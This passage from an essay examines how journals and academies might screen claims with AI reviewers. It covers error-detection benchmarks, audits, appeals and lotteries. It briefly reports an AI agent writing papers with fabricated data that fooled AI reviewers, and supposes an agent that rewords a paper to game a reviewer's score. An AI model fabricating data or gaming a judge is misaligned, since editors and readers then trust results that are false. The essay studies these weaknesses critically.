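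The system reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. Rejecting every paper with a mistake would leave almost none, so an editor has to ask whether the main claim holds despite the mistakes.

Some false alarms came from converting the PDF to text. In one paper the conversion dropped a square root, and the system flagged the formula as wrong. Others came from unusual notation. One paper clearly defined Z as a probability vector, but the system treated it as something else, probably because most papers use Z differently. This matters a lot for implausible claims. Outsiders and people with new ideas are the most likely to write in unusual ways, so an error-finder may well raise more false alarms about a strange but correct paper than about an ordinary one.

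Researchers measure how many errors such systems miss by planting errors in good papers. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers. Biswas and colleagues, who ran the AI review system at the AAAI conference, planted 783 in papers from the previous year's conference. They compared their system, which reads a paper in several stages, with a single prompt to the same kind of model. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one flaw in the method or statistics of each of 200 articles from 20 leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, and had four models review them.

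| Test | Planted errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 | 60% |
| Biswas and colleagues, single prompt | 783 | 43% |
| Biswas and colleagues, full system | 783 | 64% |
| Hamroun, four models | 1 in each of 200 articles | 17% to 60.5% |

The errors differed in difficulty, so the rows aren't a ranking. Current models probably do better than the GPT-5 systems in the first three rows, though Hamroun's October 2026 test still found large gaps between models.

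An AI error-finder can give an institution good reason to refuse a claim, but hardly any reason to accept one. Suppose it finds the fatal error in 60% of wrong claims and reports no fatal error in 90% of right ones. A report of no fatal error then has a likelihood ratio of 90/40, or 2.25, which raises the probability of a claim with a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,400. But if an expert confirms a fatal error, the argument fails as it stands, however good the rest of the paper looks.

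### Judging whether a paper is good

The largest trial of AI reviewers took place at AAAI's 2026 conference, where each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day. Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantage in identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and significance.

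This pilot tested whether AI reviews are useful as advice. People sometimes cite it as evidence that AI can decide which papers to accept, but the organisers had told the system not to give scores or recommendations. About 54% of respondents found the reviews useful and 20% did not. Only 14% of the committee members said that an AI review had changed their view of the paper.

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared 134 expert reviews of 124 draft papers with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8. A Harvard service had selected the experts and paid them well. An AI judge from another company preferred the AI reviews on every criterion, and so did former journal editors who looked at a sample. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

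Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that an AI judge will tend to favour AI reviews because AI systems think alike. Li also objects that the editors had not read the papers closely enough to notice shallow comments. King and Worthington knew about the first risk and tested for one form of it by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. The second objection seems stronger. Li searched for other comparisons and found about 20, but only a handful used authors or referees as judges.

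AI reviewers look much worse when they have to reach a verdict. Verma asked six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them, and the other two accepted about two thirds. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested 12 models on conference papers and found that most scored them higher than human reviewers had, by up to 2.43 points, while GPT-5.4 scored them lower. Hamroun's four models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of articles that leading journals had already published, but the figure was 17.5% for one model and 100% for another. An AI's recommendation to reject is therefore of little use to an editor who doesn't know which model made it and how often that model recommends rejection.

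Editors can partly correct for this by adjusting the passing score until the model accepts a sensible share of papers. This doesn't fix the ranking, though, and fabricated papers can rank high enough to pass. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reported that people can trick AI reviewers into giving higher scores. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent wrote papers with made-up data and no experiments behind them. Three OpenAI models scored the papers, with the passing score set using 200 real ICLR submissions. Up to 82% of the fabricated papers passed, depending on how the agent had written them. The models often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and then gave it a passing score anyway. When asked specifically to detect fabrication, models did barely better than chance.

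Those reviewers are now old models, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Human referees would have missed some of these papers too, because invented data can look exactly like real data in a paper.

Several of these trials measure AI reviewers by how closely their scores or decisions match those of human reviewers. That makes sense for ordinary papers, but when a true claim seems very unlikely to informed people, human reviewers get it wrong, and a model that agreed with them perfectly would reject it too. None of the trials described here included strange claims that later turned out to be right, which would be the most relevant test.

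### When the writer and the judge make the same mistakes

Adding more AI reviewers may improve screening less than adding more human reviewers, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) reports a test of eight models from different companies on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Each model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors, so the eight models were worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, rather than the roughly eight expected if their errors had been as independent as people's. Even together, they missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. None of the six remedies tested, including a more varied set of models, restored independent judgment while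 also improving the scores.

In the same study, nine AI systems also made the final decision on each paper. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that all nine contradicted the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews, compared with 5.8% after reading human reviews. The conference may have been wrong about some of these papers, but the result suggests that agreement among the nine systems deserves much less weight than an editor would naturally give it.

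Human reviewers are becoming less independent as well. In a survey Verma cites, more than half of the researchers use AI tools when they review. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper have become more alike in their criticisms as well as their wording, but it could not show how much of this change was due to AI use.

Correlated mistakes are worst when the same kind of system also wrote the paper. Suppose 1,000 people each have a wrong proof from an AI system, and an error-finder built on a similar model can detect 60% of the mistakes. If they all run it before submitting, 600 find a mistake and don't submit, and the other 400 send in their proofs. The journal then runs the same error-finder and finds almost nothing, because the proofs with mistakes it can detect were never submitted. The tool had 60% sensitivity in the journal's tests, but its sensitivity on the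 papers the journal receives is near zero. An equally sensitive checker whose mistakes were independent of the first one's would catch about 240 of the 400. Authors are right to check their work first, and the journal benefits because it receives 600 fewer wrong proofs, but it can't count the same check a second time.

AI reviewers may also prefer AI writing. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that they scored AI-written papers above matched papers by people. When people compared the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead, they preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the other evidence.

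### Trying again until the judge approves

An author whose paper fails can revise it and try again, and AI reviewers make this much easier because the author can test revisions on a similar model before resubmitting. A paper may also pass on a later attempt partly by luck, because a model's scores can vary between runs. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model in a University of Auckland study gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers.

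Suppose that an AI reviewer passes 80% of sound papers and 5% of weak ones on each try, and that the tries are independent.

| Tries allowed | Sound papers that pass | Weak papers that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| 3 | 99% | 14% | 7 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 79% | 1.3 |

A pass on the first try is about as informative as a good experiment, but an editor learns almost nothing from a pass after thirty tries. Thirty tries would cost an author less than $30 at AAAI's prices. Real tries aren't independent, because a reviewer may reject the same paper every time. But authors also revise whatever the reviewer criticized, so a later try can have a better chance than the first.

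Much of this revision is harmless or good. If the reviewer points out a missing control and the author runs it, the paper improves. But the author can often satisfy the reviewer by rewording the passage so that the gap no longer shows, which takes a minute instead of a month. An AI agent told to keep revising until the score is high enough will probably reword the passage rather than run the control.

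Institutions can limit the damage by averaging the scores from many runs, which reduces the role of luck, and by counting a revised paper as a new submission. Keeping the reviewing system secret offers only limited protection. Models from different companies share many errors, so a paper that an author has tuned against a public model has a good chance of passing the private one.

### Errors that a person can confirm

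People who want to use AI in screening have a good reply to most of this. If an AI system points to a mistake in equation 7 on page 12, an editor doesn't have to trust its verdict, because somebody can check the equation. Bianchi and colleagues propose that the system report possible mistakes and that people decide whether they are real and how much they matter. Even Li, who thinks the AI reviews he has seen are clearly worse than human ones, grants that AI is good at spotting errors.

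Confirming an error can be far quicker than finding it. In one of the papers that Bianchi and colleagues examined, a theorem claimed that a certain method always gives different graphs different outputs. The system reported a flawed step in the proof. A researcher then confirmed that the theorem itself was false by giving two different graphs, each with two points, that produce the same output. A reader can check that example by hand. Edmund Landau's students at Göttingen used to fill in a form with the page and line of a proof's first mistake, and a machine can now do that work.

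The hypothetical academy has 10,000 expert hours a month for 10,000 claims, of which 100 are sound. Suppose its error-finder identifies a real fatal error in 60% of the unsound claims and wrongly reports one in 10% of the sound ones. If an expert needs 15 minutes to confirm or reject each report, all 5,950 reports take about 1,490 hours. The academy can then refuse 5,940 unsound claims, with a stated reason for each, and keep the 10 sound claims that were wrongly reported. Full checks of the same 5,940 would have taken almost 119,000 hours. Letting the AI refuse claims on its own would have saved the 1,490 hours but lost the 10 sound claims, quite possibly the most unusual ones.

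The estimate of 15 minutes to confirm a report is doubtful. The maintainers of cURL received reports that each pointed to a specific fault and included a demonstration, and they still needed hours or days for each one. An expert may also have to understand much of a long proof before she can tell whether a step on page 200 is wrong or merely unexplained. Even at 15 minutes each, confirming the 60,000 or so reports that the academy would get from 100,000 claims would take about 15,000 hours.

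The academy could first send each report to the claimant and ask for a correction, a withdrawal or an answer. Experts would then see only the disputed reports. This works well if the reports are short. Li describes an AI-generated review with more than 30 points, and worries about authors having to reply to every one. A screening report should contain only errors that would invalidate the claim, and perhaps only the worst of them.

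Claimants can also have an AI system write a confident answer to every report, which leaves the experts reading persuasive text again. If the dispute is about one step of a mathematical proof, the academy can ask the claimant for a machine-checked proof of that step alone, which is usually much less work than formalizing the whole argument. In other fields, the claimant might have to send the missing data or rerun one analysis while someone watches. Where no such test exists, an expert has to settle the dispute by reading.

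## Appeals, waiting periods and audits of refused claims

Every triage method rejects some true claims, so an institution needs ways to recover them and to find out how many it has rejected.

### What happens to papers that journals refuse

The best evidence comes from journals, because authors usually submit a refused paper elsewhere and researchers can track what happens to it. *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014) reports that Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts sent to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, and other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts. Siler's team measured quality by citations.

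On average the editors judged well. The papers they rejected later received fewer citations than the ones they accepted, and those they rejected without review received fewer than those they rejected after review. But they rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review. If the journals had picked their 62 papers at random, they would have accepted about one of the 14 on average, and would have missed them all about 41% of the time. On this small sample, then, the editors were no better than chance at spotting exceptional papers.

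However, citations don't show that a paper is correct, because researchers also cite papers to use their methods or to refute them. Replying as executive editor of the BMJ, one of the three journals, Bloom (2014) wrote in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that its editors choose papers for their likely effect on medical practice and their broad interest. So an editor could reject a good laboratory study because doctors won't use it, without judging it to be wrong.

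*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018) is a larger study, based on a survey of researchers who wrote 10,580 ecology papers. Its results were more favorable to editors. Only 3.8% of rejected papers went on to get more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. That figure probably understates editors' mistakes, since appearing in a prominent journal itself brings a paper more citations. Each rejection also delayed publication by 234 days, which is a useful measure of how long a false refusal delays an author who keeps trying.

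Neither study could follow a paper that no journal published. In the medical sample, 189 manuscripts never appeared in another journal. A true claim so strange that every editor refused it would be among papers like those, and nobody has counted such claims.

### Appeals

The oldest remedy is to let the claimant appeal to someone else. In the United States, a patent applicant whose claims an examiner has rejected twice can appeal to a board of administrative judges, and then to the courts, as Newman did. In recent years the board has completely overturned the examiner in roughly a third of these appeals. Because an appeal costs a large company more than $3,000 in fees, plus a lawyer, applicants mostly appeal when they have a good case, so this rate doesn't show how many of all refusals are mistakes.

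arXiv's appeals are lighter. According to *Appealing a moderation decision*, its help page on the subject, the author has to explain why the moderators should reconsider and describe the research in detail. A volunteer appellate moderator then looks at the paper again, usually within two weeks. The author gets no detailed feedback, and the decision is final, although a section chair may review whether moderators followed the procedure. Sometimes arXiv will hear an appeal only after a journal has accepted the paper, and even that may not be enough. The astronomer Phillip Helbig could not get a paper into arXiv's astrophysics section after *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* had published it.

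Appeals use up expert time when an institution has the least to spare. The hypothetical academy, which receives 10,000 claims a month and can check 500, refuses 9,500. If a fifth of those claimants appeal and each appeal takes two hours, the appeals take 3,800 hours, more than a third of the 10,000 hours the academy has. If AI tools make appeals easy to write and every refused claimant appeals, they take 19,000 hours.

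Appeals come from the most confident people, who aren't necessarily right. The Paris Academy's circle squarers would have appealed every refusal. Someone who has a correct proof from an AI system but doesn't understand it may not know what to write in an appeal.

arXiv won't consider repeated requests that contain no new information, and a busy institution could go further. It could hear an appeal only if the claimant brings something that is quick to check, such as a machine-checked proof of the step in dispute, or a test report from a laboratory the institution trusts. Most appeals would then take minutes. This does little for a claimant who can't afford the laboratory, but that person would probably have lost an appeal on paper as well.

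### Publishing without approving

arXiv moderators who don't want to accept a paper in its proper field or refuse it can put it in the general physics or general mathematics section. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) quotes an observer who calls this "tagging instead of closing". The paper stays online under its author's name for readers to judge.

In 2022 arXiv's moderators moved a paper by N. Zen from the superconductivity section to general physics. The paper reported high-temperature superconductivity in a metal sheet full of holes. Such claims are usually wrong, but an important one could be right. The move took a moderator a few minutes, and a physicist who wants to try the experiment can still find the paper.

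Physicists know what the label means, though, and Reyes-Galindo argues that the category can make a paper invisible. A newcomer couldn't tell, because arXiv presents general physics as one subject among many. Some good work ends up there too. The first of the 61 papers in arXiv's list of general physics submissions for that month, *Authors and titles for December 2012* (2012), later appeared in *Physical Review D*, a leading journal. If AI-generated claims turned 61 papers into 6,000, even the few physicists who browse the section would probably stop.

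A holding place like this is still much better than deletion, because somebody can go back to the claims later. A proof that would have taken a specialist a month to check in 2012 may take a program an afternoon now. An institution can run each new generation of checking tools over its refused proofs only if it has kept them.

### Sealed deposits

The Paris Academy has a different way of accepting claims without judging them. Since 1735 anyone has been able to leave it a sealed envelope, a *pli cacheté*, containing a discovery. The Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004) states that a deposit gives the contents a definite date without publication and confers no patent rights. The author can ask the Academy to open the envelope after two years. A commission then reads it, consulting outside experts if necessary. After a hundred years the Academy may open it without a request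 from the author.

People deposited more than 18,000 envelopes between 1735 and 2012, and only a small fraction had them opened or took them back, according to the French magazine Pour la Science (2013). Wolfgang Doeblin, a young mathematician serving in the French army, sealed his work on random motion in one of them in February 1940 and died a few months later. When the commission opened it in 2000, mathematicians recognised him as a pioneer of the subject. By then, others had long since worked out the theory independently. The envelope preserved Doeblin's claim to credit, but nobody else could use his results while it was sealed.

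Some of the deposits contained mistakes. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, which he detected as a faint brightening of a screen. The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed, and Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays. Blondlot had made sealed deposits before four of his 14 published notes on the subject, and he never asked the Academy to open them. These deposits did no harm, but the more than 300 articles that scientists published on N-rays within three years wasted a great deal of time.

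According to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*, most deposits now come from people outside universities and research institutes, and some authors turn to the Academy because a journal has refused their work. Many of these people want an expert's approval and a record that they were first. The Academy can give them the record in a few minutes.

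A modern version doesn't need an archive. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file. A claimant can publish the string today and the file later, and anyone can confirm that the two match. But someone could publish strings for 10,000 AI-generated conjectures and later reveal only the one that came true, which is another case of multiple testing. The Academy's limit of two envelopes per author per year happens to guard against this.

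### Two years of waiting

A waiting period can test a claim if enough people examine it during that time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets three conditions before the institute will consider paying a million dollars for a solution to one of its seven problems. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute must have published the solution, at least two years must have passed since then, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. It doesn't accept solutions directly or explain its decisions. Journals and their readers check the proofs, so even a thousand wrong ones would make almost no work for the institute.

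Two years without a refutation is stronger evidence for a claim if experts have tried to check it. Suppose readers find the fatal error in 95% of wrong proofs of a famous problem within two years, and raise an unanswered objection to 1% of correct ones. Surviving that long would then have a likelihood ratio of 99/5, or about 20. The institute states in its rules that a plausible solution will be "effectively unmissable", which is right for seven famous problems. But if nobody opens a paper, it survives whether it is right or wrong, and the likelihood ratio is 1. A journal that accepted claims just because nobody had refuted them in two years would accept nearly everything.

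The two-year waiting period has not started for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released a four-page note and a very large amount of Lean code, but no journal has published either. If one did so this month, the institute could consider the prize in December 2028 at the earliest. Under its rules, the institute also won't consider supplementary material from the author, so it isn't clear how it would treat a proof that exists only as code. The institute can relax the conditions on where a solution appears if experts advise that the solution is probably correct.

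The only Millennium Prize awarded so far took longer than the minimum waiting period. Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him the prize in 2010 (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026), though he declined the money.

Waiting can add very little to mathematicians' knowledge of whether the Riemann proof is correct, because the Lean community certified it within a day. The Clay Mathematics Institute is waiting for mathematicians to understand the proof. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said that the road to a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. The institute acknowledged that it wrote the rules when formal verification was much less developed, but it thinks the unhurried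 process is still valuable.

That is a reasonable policy for a prize meant to reward understanding. It would be a bad test of truth for a journal or an academy, since a number theorist who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis has no reason to wait until 2028. Waiting helps more when readers have to rely on a written argument, because people can still find errors in it.

### Checking refused claims at random

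None of these devices shows how many true claims an institution refuses. The direct way to find out is to check a random sample of refused claims properly. Nikolic, in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, complains that editors' most discretionary decisions are the least checkable, and wants editors to record their reasons and measure their reliability, as they expect researchers to do.

Suppose an institution refuses 10,000 claims a month, fully checks 100 of them, and finds none sound. If 3% of the refused claims were sound, the chance of drawing 100 unsound ones would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The institution can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the refused claims are sound. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* checks find no sound claims. The chance of finding none is close to e^(−*np*), where *p* is the true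 share of sound claims, and it falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.

At 10,000 claims a month, a limit of 3% still allows for up to 300 sound ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 checks that find no sound claims. At 20 hours each, that is 60,000 hours, or six months of the academy's entire capacity. Combining a year of monthly audits could lower the limit to 0.25%, but only if the claims stayed much the same all year, and new AI models come out too often for that.

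The academy could easily report a clean audit in a month when it had refused more than a third of the sound claims it received. If it spends 400 of its 500 checks on the highest-scoring claims and 100 on an audit, it finds about 62 of the 100 sound claims, compared with 66 if it skips the audit. The other 38 make up about 0.4% of the 9,600 refused claims, so an audit of 100 refusals would find no sound claims about two times in three.

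Audits are much better at detecting a large rise in the share of refused claims that are correct. Suppose a journal refuses all claimed proofs of famous conjectures because only one in 10,000 is correct, and a new AI model raises that to one in 100. Without an audit, the journal would not notice. If it checks 100 refused proofs a month, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one correct proof in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. If the proofs are written in Lean and the formal statements of the conjectures are already agreed, it can check every proof instead of a sample.

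The experts checking the claims shouldn't know which ones were refused, or they will expect to find nothing in them. Mixing the audited claims in with ordinary ones is easy, and the Benveniste case showed how much it matters whether the people counting know what they are supposed to see.

### Drawing lots

An institution can make part of the decision by lottery instead of auditing claims after refusing them, and some research funders already use lotteries. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some small grants for unconventional ideas by drawing lots among the proposals that qualify. In a survey of applicants, 63% found this acceptable. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots between proposals that its panels can't rank against each other, and the British Academy has used a similar method for small grants since 2022.

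The case for lotteries depends on how well reviewers can rank good proposals. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, in work that Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents for students. They found that reviewers' scores predicted a project's later output even after allowing for the applicant's earlier record. A score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers. But Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the grants with the best scores and found that the scores barely predicted which of them would do well. Like the medical editors, the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak work than at ranking the strongest.

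This evidence covers only funded projects, and little is known yet about whether projects chosen by lottery turn out better or worse. Still, it suggests using a lottery only for mid-scoring proposals, where scores are least informative, and excluding the clearly bad ones.

The academy could spend 450 of its 500 checks on the highest-scoring claims and choose the other 50 at random from the next 1,000. On the earlier assumptions about its scores, those 50 checks would find about one sound claim, compared with two if it checked the next 50 in the ranking instead. Finding one fewer a month, out of 66, is a small loss. If the screen underrates surprising claims, as real screens probably do, the academy may lose nothing. It could also use the random checks to estimate each month how many sound claims lie just below its cutoff.

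A lottery is less risky for the academy than for a funder, because a winning claim gets only a full check. If the claim is wrong, the academy loses 20 hours rather than a grant.

The weakness of the lottery is that people can enter many times. Someone with an AI system can submit 200 slightly different versions of the same claim, and if all of them land in the middle group, each with a 5% chance, at least one is almost certain to be drawn. The academy would have to limit each person to one entry, and it would face the same problems with borrowed names that arXiv has with its monthly cap.
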